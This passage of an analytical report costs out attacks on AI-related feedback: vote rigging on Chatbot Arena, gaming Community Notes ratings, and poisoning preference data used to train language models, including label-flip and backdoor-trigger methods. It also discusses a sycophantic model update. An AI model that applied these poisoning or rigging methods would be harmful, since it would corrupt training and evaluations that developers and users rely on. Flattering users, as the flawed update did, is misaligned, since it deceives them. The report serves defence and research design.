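cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of recognising the target

Attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440 in total, by one estimate. All of that goes on collecting sample answers to train the program that recognises the target, because the estimate treats the actions themselves as almost free. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 45,000 contests would need 125 hours, which would cost about $2,100 at $17 an hour. The $440 therefore applies only to a fully automated attack on an undefended site, and Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots.

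In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had their attacker vote in every contest, including those that Huang and colleagues' attacker skipped. The attacker voted for whichever result helped the target most. With 20,000 new votes, this raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target gained at least five places even when it never appeared.

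Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place. In this simulation the attacker knew every model's identity. In a smaller test with 25 models and imperfect recognition, the average gain was three to five places.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found far smaller numbers in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They could change the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by adding nine, but they chose which two models each added vote compared, whereas Arena chooses for its voters. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if all pairs were equally likely, an attacker would have to enter about 18,000 contests for one particular pair to come up nine times. In two other sets of Arena votes, on images and web development, even adding 5% more votes didn't change the top model.

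Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake the model ahead of it by enough that their margins of error no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. An AI developer who acts on a ranking only when the margins of error don't overlap is therefore much harder to mislead than one who acts on rank alone.

### How much the early defences added

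By the time of the 2025 studies, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. Its operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Requiring logins raises the price of an account, and rate limits reduce m. If the site allows 100 contests per account, the 45,000 contests in the second-to-first attack require 450 accounts, which cost $117 at the average American price of a code. A limit of ten contests raises this to 4,500 accounts and $1,170, which is still less than the labour. At the Japanese price, the 4,500 accounts would cost about $22,000. A rate limit on its own therefore adds little to the cost of an attack if accounts are cheap.

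Huang and colleagues also suggested ignoring votes on prompts that someone had already used. They reasoned that the attacker would then have to train a new recognition program for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for 45,000 contests. But Min and colleagues found that their program could recognise models from answers to new prompts without retraining, so the defence would probably add much less to the attacker's costs.

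Another defence compares each voter's record with the votes of typical users. It caught attackers who voted at random in contests without the target, but not those who followed the published ranking in those contests. Huang and colleagues could catch the second group by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for voters who followed the errors. Larger alterations made this method work better but made the public ranking less accurate.

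Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. This cut their attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. The filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

### Manipulation without false votes

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues show that an attacker can also change a ranking by choosing the prompts or nominating the competing models. They tested each method on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The voting and prompting attacks could add up to 10,000 votes, and the nomination attack could add up to ten copies of a model.

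| Method | Largest gain in rank |
|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating the scores before each vote | 20 places |
| False votes, using a simple rule | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts that suit the target | 15 places |
| Nominating copies of another model | 15 places |
| Nominating copies and choosing prompts | 45 places |

False votes could raise 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and a gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of close scores were the easiest to move. These results assume that the attacker can tell which models are answering. In a separate test with ordinary prompts, Fleisig and colleagues identified most open-weight models with over 80% precision, but reached only 40% to 50% for three OpenAI models, where guessing would have given 25%. Huang and colleagues achieved higher accuracy by choosing prompts that drew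 out differences between models.

An attacker can avoid having to recognize the target's answers by asking questions in an area where the target does well and then voting honestly. Prompts in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 prompts were enough to shift some ranks. Sorting prompts by features such as mathematics or creativity worked nearly as well as sorting them by language. A check for dishonest votes can't detect this attack because the votes are honest. The same distortion could arise by accident if many speakers of one language joined the site.

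Nomination works because a model's score depends on which other models are in the contest. Suppose model B beats model A 55% of the time. A wins 70% of the time against a third model, C, and B wins 62% of the time against C. If every pair is compared equally often, Arena's method ranks models by their average win rate, so B leads with 58.5% to A's 57.5%. If someone then enters an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 61.7% and B's to 59.7%, so A takes the lead although no model has improved.

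In the Arena data, adding ten copies of the right model raised one target from 19th place to fourth, but most gains were between one and seven places. The 45-place gain was also exceptional. When Fleisig and colleagues combined nomination with chosen prompts, only nine models rose more than ten places.

The price of nomination depends little on fake accounts, because ordinary visitors vote for free once Arena accepts a model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, requires a listed model to be available to the public and to collect at least 1,000 votes. An attacker would have to publish ten near-identical models and get Arena to accept them, so the main protection is Arena's decision about which models to admit.

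Developers have a simpler reason to submit copies of their own models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that under certain conditions a developer with a competitive model gains by entering it again. Each entry's score depends partly on luck in the votes, so a second copy gives the developer another chance to rank first. If two developers have equally good models, each has an even chance of first place, but if one enters two copies, its chance rises to two in three. Arena lets developers test several variants before release, but it marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck.

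Fleisig and colleagues know of no leaderboard that defends against nomination by outsiders or against chosen prompts. They suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that extra Hungarian questions can't outweigh everything else. To limit nomination, an operator can refuse to admit many similar models at once. They also tested a formula, adapted from Nauru's voting system, that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The formula cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8.

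### How the cost grows with the leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues repeated their attacks on datasets ranging from a quarter to twice the original size. Changing the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain each time, so the number of votes an attacker needs on a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the total.

Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If a small gain takes 2% of the votes, an attacker needs 2,000 votes on a leaderboard with 100,000 and 100,000 votes on Arena's. This estimate assumes the pattern holds at 25 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment, which included repeated votes. But Huang and colleagues' results fit the pattern fairly well. To raise one of the leading models by one place, their attacker had to enter between 18,000 and 60,000 contests, or 1% to 4% of all the votes.

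The same percentages of five million contests come to between 50,000 and 200,000. At ten seconds each and $17 an hour, the labour would cost roughly $2,400 to $9,400, not counting the cost of accounts and any penalty. Automation would lower this figure, and good bot detection would raise it.

The total number of votes on the leaderboard matters less for a new model, because its score depends on its own votes. When a model has just reached the minimum of 1,000 votes, its score is cheap to change even on a leaderboard with millions. Arena may also show new models more often, so the attacker waits less time for the target model to appear.

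### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Some rating systems are designed to stop attackers from winning just by casting more votes. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have similar systems, and developers have begun to use such ratings to train AI programs that write notes.

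Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The program models each one as

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. Viewpoint is a position on a single scale, which in practice mostly reflects politics. X normally shows a note if its quality score exceeds 0.40.

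Suppose half of the raters sit at −0.5 on the scale and half at +0.5, and that the overall average and the raters' generosity are both 0.17. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the program attributes the difference to slant. The predicted rating at the centre of the scale is 0.5, so the quality score is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16, and the note stays hidden. Another thousand favourable ratings from the same side wouldn't change this. If both sides rate the note 1, its score is 0.66 and it appears. (The penalty on large values makes real scores somewhat lower.)

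The program is vulnerable because it infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which an attacker controls. In a simulation, an attacker spread 100 fake accounts across most of the viewpoint scale. When such accounts all praise the same note, they look like people with opposing views who agree about it.

Selvam and colleagues then estimated how many extra ratings would push a note above 0.40. They used real notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The ranges below depend on how extreme the fake accounts' viewpoints can be.

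| Note's score before the attack | Share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The attack therefore works mainly on mediocre notes, not on those raters have clearly rejected. A handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes back below the threshold.

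In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's score. If every rater so far is at −0.5 and has rated the note 1, the program has no evidence of slant and predicts a 1 at the centre. Then someone at −1 rates it 0. A straight line through those two points predicts a 2 at the centre. The penalty on large values reduces the increase, but the score can still go up. A monitor that looks only for suspicious praise would miss such a rating.

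### What it costs to change a note

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of changing one note at

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| c_m | Training a program to predict how the system will score a note | About $0 |
| n_v | Ratings needed to change the note | 10 |
| n_a | Accounts needed for each rating that counts | 1 |
| c_a | Keeping one eligible account | $3 a month |
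| c_v | Casting one rating by hand | $0.05 |

The total is 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50. Nearly all of it pays for phone plans, because X requires a verified number from a trusted carrier. The ten-cent codes in the Cambridge index may not meet that requirement.

The $30.50 covers one month and one note, but not the preparation. An account must be six months old before it can rate notes. If the attacker pays for the phone plans for all six months, ten accounts cost $180. The simulated accounts also rated 100 other notes each to establish their viewpoints, which adds $50 at five cents a rating. On these assumptions, the first attack costs about $230. But the attacker can reuse the accounts, and changing ten notes in the final month lowers the cost to about $24 per note.

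X has safeguards outside the core calculation that make it riskier to reuse accounts. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, although an attacker with accounts on both sides can supply these ratings.

Displaying a bad note also attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. They are a rating system's closest equivalent to traders who bet against a manipulator, and the formula doesn't include them. So the $30.50 is the price of getting a note past the core calculation, and keeping it on display could cost more. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system unusually well but also have an interest in how secure it looks.

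### Letting a random sample of raters decide

An attacker with ten accounts can rate the same note with all ten because raters choose what they rate. If the system instead picks a random sample of eligible raters for each note, most of the attacker's accounts won't be in it. This raises n_a in the formula. If the system samples 1% of raters, the attacker needs 100 accounts for each rating that counts.

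For ten ratings, that means 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which raises the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. The system picks ten of the 1,000 accounts on average, but it picks at least ten only about 54% of the time. To be 95% sure of getting ten ratings, the attacker needs about 1,570 accounts, which cost roughly $4,700. If a way around the carrier check cut the price of an account to ten cents, the same 1,570 would cost $157, so sampling works best where accounts are expensive.

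The hundredfold increase holds only if the attacker still needs ten ratings. A 1% sample also leaves out 99% of honest raters, and Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings are generally easier to change. If a note would normally get 200 honest ratings, a 1% sample might contain only two, and a few false ones could outweigh them. To prevent this, the system has to ask enough of the sampled people to respond.

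X has adopted a version that avoids part of this problem. Anyone can still rate any note, but the program also calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. An attacker therefore has to influence both groups of raters, and honest raters can still respond quickly to a new post. Selvam and colleagues used their formula to calculate the benefit of sampling, but did not measure how X's version has performed against real attackers.

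## Pricing an attack on feedback used in training

An attacker who submits false ratings for use in training faces the same kinds of costs as one who submits false votes to a leaderboard. But false ratings change the model itself rather than its rank, and it is much harder to predict how many are needed to produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

### From one false rating to a changed model

Suppose an AI company asks users to compare two answers about the port strike. Answer A is accurate, and answer B falsely reports a strike vote. The reward model scores A one point above B, so it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. A user who works for the wholesaler picks B.

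Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each choice changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The model gave A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27, so the false choice of B narrows the gap almost three times as much as an honest choice of A widens it.

Training stops shifting the scores once they match the recorded choices. If 73 of 100 honest users pick A and 27 pick B, the attacker needs 46 false choices of B to make the two answers score equally. A language model trained on these scores may then falsely report strike votes more often, including in answers about other ports.

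Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. The arithmetic is similar to that for a reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the fact that reversing a choice always changes the push by the same amount, here 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker who can see the comparisons can therefore work out beforehand which ones are most worth reversing. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) defines the cost of an attack as the smallest number of reversals that moves the model to the attacker's target.

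### What an ordinary user could do

Many experiments let the attacker write the rated answers, as a dishonest data supplier could. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, and gave a thumbs-up when it did. The researchers mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on all of them. They then asked the trained model about the same subjects without the attacker's prompts.

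| False content | Training method | Multiple-choice answers that were false | Open-ended answers that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 51% to 65% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 81% | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

KTO learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. Before training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time for the invented animal and 34% of the time for the financial news. Its scores on a general ability test barely changed after training, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

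Hillel and colleagues call the DPO result comparable to the KTO one, but 11% is a far smaller effect than 51% to 65%. The model also rarely repeated invented facts when it had to answer in its own words, doing so in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were false. The insecure code is more worrying because the model could already write it, so the ratings only had to make it do so regularly.

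The researchers did all of this in a laboratory with simulated ratings. GPT-5 also produced the false statement 43% of the time when they prompted it this way, but they didn't train it on any ratings. A commercial developer may also filter feedback before using it.

### Other measurements

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that false feedback could plant a secret trigger in a model. By 2024, researchers were manipulating models with only 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data, according to *SAFER* (2025).

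Newer results vary widely. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons in a DPO run favoured answers that criticised AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded in about 30% of tests on a Pythia model but only 7% on a Qwen model, and both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

Yet both had learned the false preferences almost perfectly. Pythia gave the false answer a higher probability than the honest one in 98.7% of pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. A possible explanation is that DPO only has to make one answer more likely than the other, so both can remain unlikely. A developer who measures how many false preferences a model has learned may therefore overestimate how much its behaviour has changed.

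*DPOison-VL* (2026) redirected four models that handle both images and text with only 2% false data, without disrupting their normal behaviour. The attack calculated how far each candidate comparison would reduce the model's preference for the honest answer, and used the most effective ones. A share of false comparisons that proved harmless when they were ordinary may be enough to redirect a model when an attacker chooses them this carefully.

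### A share of the data or a number of ratings

Researchers usually report false feedback as a share of all feedback because training averages the effects of all the data. If twice as many honest users compare the two answers about the strike, the attacker needs twice as many false choices to have the same effect.

But most honest feedback is about subjects other than the one under attack. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 false ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. They found that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Their explanation is that the false ratings all push in the same direction, while ratings of recipes or essays hardly affect the answer to a question about the stock market. An attack's success probably depends on the share of ratings on the attacked subject that are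 false, which can be close to 100% if few other people ask about it.

Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a model that learned from example answers rather than preferences, with a person's name as the trigger. Poisoned examples alone didn't make the model misbehave more when the name appeared. Mixing them with clean examples written by a "teacher" model raised the rate of bad answers to as much as 74.6%. The highest rate was 33.6% when the clean examples came from the original model.

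The choice between share and number makes an enormous difference to the price. If F false ratings must reach the training data, and the company trains on a fraction s of the ratings it receives,

cost = (F / s) × (price of a rating + price of an account / ratings per account)

Suppose the company trains on 1% of the ratings it collects, each rating costs five cents in labour, and each account costs 26 cents and gives ten ratings. If an attack needs 100 false ratings in the training data, the attacker must submit 10,000, which costs about $760. If it needs 10% of a million training ratings, the attacker must submit 10 million, which costs about $760,000. Both figures assume that the company's filters catch nothing. For obscure subjects, a designer should use the lower figure until tests on the actual model justify a higher one.

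### Why the effect can outlast the attack

A ranking can be repaired by deleting the false votes. If a model has already learned from false ratings, the developer has to notice the problem and then return to an earlier version or train again, because deleting the ratings doesn't undo what the model learned.

Further training on honest data may not undo an attack. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) corrupted a small Qwen model with examples of reasoning rather than ratings, and then trained it on 10,000 clean preference pairs about mathematics. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model also became worse at its legitimate tasks.

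A corrupted reward model can also keep doing damage after the false ratings stop. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attackers wanted a language model to praise a chosen name. The language model wrote several answers, the corrupted reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those picks. After three rounds, it praised the name on at least 95% of test prompts for every name tested with one dataset and for four of six names with another. Negative opinions were harder to instil, and no attack worked if the reward model had learned the false preference only weakly.

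### AI note writers trained on community ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning community ratings into a training reward for AI programs that write Community Notes on X. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft and combine the predictions into an expected quality score. The AI writer would earn more reward for drafts with higher scores. People's ratings of the finished notes would still decide which ones appear.

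Anyone who can shift the ratings could then shift the reward. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of changing one note at about $30, not counting the expense of preparing the accounts. Under the proposal, the same false ratings would also train the reward model on a false picture of what each side likes, and could affect notes on posts the attacker has never seen. Neither paper measured how many false ratings this would take. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applied the same idea to research papers, using citations as the community's ratings, so an attacker would need to manipulate citations instead.

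X already uses part of the proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own Community Writer, which wrote 52% of the notes displayed on X in June 2026. One of its models is a version of Grok trained with "inputs about what people previously found helpful". It is unclear from this description whether the predicted quality score is the reward. AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown quickly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* attributed 13.9% of displayed notes to all AI writers combined between September 2025 and March 2026.

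Ratings also steer the Community Writer without any training. A program checks the ratings on the Writer's notes every 60 seconds and can delete a note after only three or four ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. An attacker might therefore need only a few early "not helpful" ratings to keep a correction off a post, though the program also accounts for how the ratings divide by viewpoint.

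X limits how many notes an AI account may submit, based on its recent success rate. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500. Take a small writer with 100 recent notes, 20 of them on display and none rated unhelpful. An attacker who gets ten of the 20 taken off display halves the success rate and could cut the daily limit from 500 to 50. (X has special rules for sudden drops, so the actual cut may differ.)

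### Seven raters, by mean and by median

The way ratings are combined affects how many people an attacker must control. Suppose seven people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The attacker replaces the people with the lowest ratings with false raters who always give 10.

| False raters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3 |
| One | 4.1 | 3 |
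| Three | 6.3 | 4 |
| Four | 7.3 | 10 |

Three false raters more than double the mean but can't lift the median above the highest honest rating. A fourth gives the attacker a majority and raises the median to 10. Medians of market prices fail the same way once the attacker controls more than half the weight.

A median therefore protects a fixed panel much better than an open website. An attacker has to corrupt four of its members to control a panel of seven. If a site has 100 honest raters and open registration, the attacker needs only 101 fake accounts, which cost about $26 in total at the US price of a phone verification code.

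The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If four people mildly like an answer and give it 6, while three find it harmful and give it 0, the median is 6 and the mean is 3.4.

### What truthful feedback costs in accuracy

Real people with one account each may also misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters have a reason to do so once they understand how the system combines their answers. A method of combining answers is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report.

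*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods fail this test. In one example, there are two raters and two features, which could be brevity and humour. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1, or 0.5 to each rater, against 0.75 for B.

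The first rater can change this by pretending to dislike humour as much as they like brevity. A then seems worthless to them, its total drops to 0.5, and the system chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. In the worst case, one lying rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

Completely removing the incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof relies on the classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

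Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. It assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours, the group's loss is at most about

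√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

By this formula, guaranteeing half the loss takes four times as many raters, each making 64 times as many comparisons. The real requirement may be lower because the formula is an upper limit, but the paper has no experiments to show by how much. Strategyproofness also doesn't stop someone from running extra accounts. A person who controls four of seven accounts doesn't need to lie, because their real preference is already the median.

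*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies other strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by lying. One of them picks a rater at random and follows that person's choice, so an attacker who controls one in seven accounts still decides the outcome one time in seven on average.

When the truth comes out later, a system can give more weight to raters who have been right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses the example of drivers reporting congestion, which road sensors confirm after a delay. Hao and Duan prove that their weighting rewards honest reports, and that its total shortfall against the most accurate rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while a median's grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the proof concerns raters who want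 long-term influence or pay. An attacker who needs only one false answer could report honestly for months to gain influence before giving it.

Filters have a similar weakness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses known differences in quality between models to judge how reliable each user's preferences are. Someone who rates honestly on everything except port strikes would probably pass. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* instead discards the comparisons that would change the model most if reversed. Some of the discarded comparisons will be honest, so the defence reduces accuracy somewhat even when nobody attacks.

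For mathematics and code, a developer can replace raters with a program that checks the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this keeps false preferences out of training. Such a program cannot check whether an answer is tactful or a summary is fair.

### When honest feedback misleads

OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 had much the same effect as an attack, but there were no fake accounts to remove. Users clicked thumbs-up on answers they liked. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

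OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness. According to its longer account, the company tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up clicks will do well on such a test. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that the company released the model even though expert testers had raised concerns about its behaviour.

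OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave each reward, but a hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while a model trained on clicks scores the flattering answer two points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main model, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though no user has changed their behaviour.

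The same weights determine how many false choices an attacker needs to make flattery win. At 80%, the attacker must widen the click model's gap from two points to four, which takes about 5,600 false choices for every 1,000 honest ones under the Bradley–Terry formula. At 60%, the attacker needs none because flattery already wins.

Neither a median nor a strategyproof rule would have prevented the problem, because most users may sincerely have preferred the flattering answers. Li and colleagues worry about a similar failure in Community Notes, "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer learns to produce persuasive notes that raters like but that aren't accurate. The remedy in both cases is to measure something closer to what the developer wants. After the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could also make attacks more expensive, since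 an attacker might have to keep fake accounts active for weeks instead of clicking once.

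## Measuring the cost in a running system and choosing defences

The formulas give the cost of an attack only if the designer knows how other traders will respond. A designer can find out by deliberately pushing the signal and watching how they react.

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent decides every Monday at noon whether to hire an outside trucking firm for the week. A contract in a logarithmic market pays $1 if the week turns out to be busy. Hiring costs $27,000 and saves $50,000 in a busy week, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a busy week is above 54%. The agent hires if the contract closes at 54 cents or more. This week the contract trades at 50 cents, and the true chance of a busy week is 50%. The trucking firm would make $5,000 on the job. Trading stops when the agent reads the price, and the bets settle on how busy the week was, whether or not the company hired anyone.

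### Naming the decision and the benefit

The first step of the test is to find the smallest change in the signal that would flip the decision, which here is four points. This gap varies from week to week, and a patient attacker will wait until it is small, so the designer should also check past prices to see how often the market closed within a point or two of the threshold.

Next, the designer estimates the attacker's benefit by listing everyone who would gain from each action and taking the largest plausible gain. The list should include people with bets in other markets and groups that could share the cost of an attack.

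At a 50% chance of a busy week, hiring costs the company $27,000 and saves it $25,000 on average, so a false hire costs it $2,000. Whether an attack is worth making depends on the trucking firm's $5,000, but the company should spend no more than $2,000 on preventing one.

### Pushing the signal at random

The designer needs either a test copy of the market or the participants' consent. A copy should have the same rules, liquidity and traders as the original, and the traders must be able to win and lose real money. In a live market, participants can agree to random test trades over the next three months without learning the dates. The agent should ignore the market during a test, or the test may cause a false hire. Rasooly and Rozzi (2023), in *Experimental evidence on price manipulability*, publicly registered their plan and obtained ethics board approval before trading.

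A random draw then decides whether to push each market up, push it down or leave it alone, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's 817-market experiment. Comparing the pushed markets with the untouched ones shows whether upward and downward pushes last equally well. A week after their five-point pushes, the markets pushed up were about 4.3 points above the untouched ones, and those pushed down were about 3.1 points below. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but a designer who worries about only one direction should measure that direction separately.

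For each push, the tester records the outlay, the loss once the bets settle, and the hourly price starting a day before the trade. The tester also measures the half-life, which is the time it takes for half of the price change to disappear. It should be calculated from the average gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down, because news can move any single market.

If more than half of the push remains when the test ends, the designer should report only that the half-life is longer than the test. On Manifold, the rate of decay in the first week implied a half-life of about 17 days, but more than half of the push remained after 60 days.

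The tester should repeat the pushes shortly before the close and try several sizes, such as two, four and eight points, because Rasooly and Rozzi's experiments did not test the effect of size.

The designer can then plot the attacker's expected loss against the distortion that remains when the agent reads the price, and draw a horizontal line at the attacker's benefit. Any distortion to the left of the crossing point costs the attacker less than the benefit. In the delivery company's market with b = 10,000 and no correction, the expected loss reaches $5,000 only when the price is at about 90 cents.

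For votes and ratings, the designer can add false entries to a copy of the records and recalculate the ranking or retrain a small model. This avoids misleading anyone, but it doesn't show whether the operator would detect the false accounts.

### How many markets the test needs

To compare markets pushed up with markets pushed down, the designer needs roughly

markets in each direction = 21 × (σ / δ)²

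Here δ is the gap the designer wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of ordinary price movements over the same period, both in points. The factor of 21 gives a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The designer can calculate σ from past prices before making any test trades.

In their analysis plan, Rasooly and Rozzi expected a gap of 3 points after a week and used 11 for the spread of prices. The sample-size formula then gives 283 markets in each direction, or 566 for both, and an untouched group raises the total to 849. They call the 11 a variance, but the formula gives these numbers only if it is a standard deviation. A designer who used 11 as the variance would test 52 markets instead of 566.

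Prices varied less than the plan assumed. The published margins of error imply that σ was about 5 points after a week, after adjusting for each market's starting price. The table uses these results for a test in which four-point pushes start the two groups eight points apart, and the designer wants to know whether half of that gap remains.

| Time after the push | Ordinary price movement (σ) | Markets to push, both directions together |
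|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 points | about 12 |
| 1 week | 5 points | about 70 |
| 30 days | 11 points | about 300 |
| 60 days | 16 points | about 650 |

The one-day figure assumes that price movements grow with the square root of time, which fits the other three rows. A dozen markets may be enough to detect an average effect but are too few to show which kinds of market recover slowly.

Measuring how much of a push remains takes more data than showing that some of it remains. The designer would have to push about 650 markets to estimate the share left after a week to within ten percentage points.

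At one market a week, the delivery company would need more than a year to collect 70 markets. It could run parallel markets on other questions, or measure recovery over hours instead of days. Pushing the same market repeatedly is less informative because the same few traders respond each time.

Test trades can be cheap, though they cost more in deeper markets. Rasooly and Rozzi put only $1,729 in total into the markets in their follow-up experiment.

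### Signs of a flawed test

If the margin of error covers both a full recovery and no recovery, there were too few markets to tell which happened. A designer shouldn't describe such a result as "no lasting effect".

Participants may also have learned the schedule. If so, the price records will often show trading picking up before the test trades, or prices recovering faster on test days than after other sudden moves. Traders can also learn to recognise the test from its pattern. Rasooly and Rozzi cut their pushes from five points to four in the follow-up because their first paper was already circulating, and a series of identical five-point moves might have looked suspicious. If later pushes fade faster than earlier ones, traders may have noticed the test.

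If the untouched markets move whenever the tester pushes a related market, traders are spreading the price change to them, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided closely related questions, and their estimates barely changed when they dropped the most similar markets.

Excluding markets after seeing the results can also bias a test. Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 849 markets and later discarded 32 that broke the study's rules, but checked that keeping them made no difference.

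Even a sound test can underestimate the danger if it includes only single attempts to move the crowd or market judgment. Some test runs should therefore give a skilled person a budget and a target and let them choose the method.

### What liquidity alone would cost

If nobody corrects the price before Monday noon, pushing it from 0.50 to 0.54 has an expected loss of 0.00321 × b. That loss reaches the trucking firm's $5,000 only when b is about 1.56 million. The company, as the market's sponsor, would then risk losing up to $1.08 million a week.

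The company would usually pay less than that maximum. But even in a week when traders correctly move the price from 50 to 57 cents, it would pay them about $15,000 on average. A false hire costs only $2,000, so liquidity alone makes no sense here as a defence.

### Requiring a wider lead

The company could tell the agent to hire only when the price is at least ten points above even odds, instead of four. The attacker must then push the price to 0.60, which costs more, so setting b to about 245,000 is enough to deter the attack. The worst-case subsidy falls to about $170,000.

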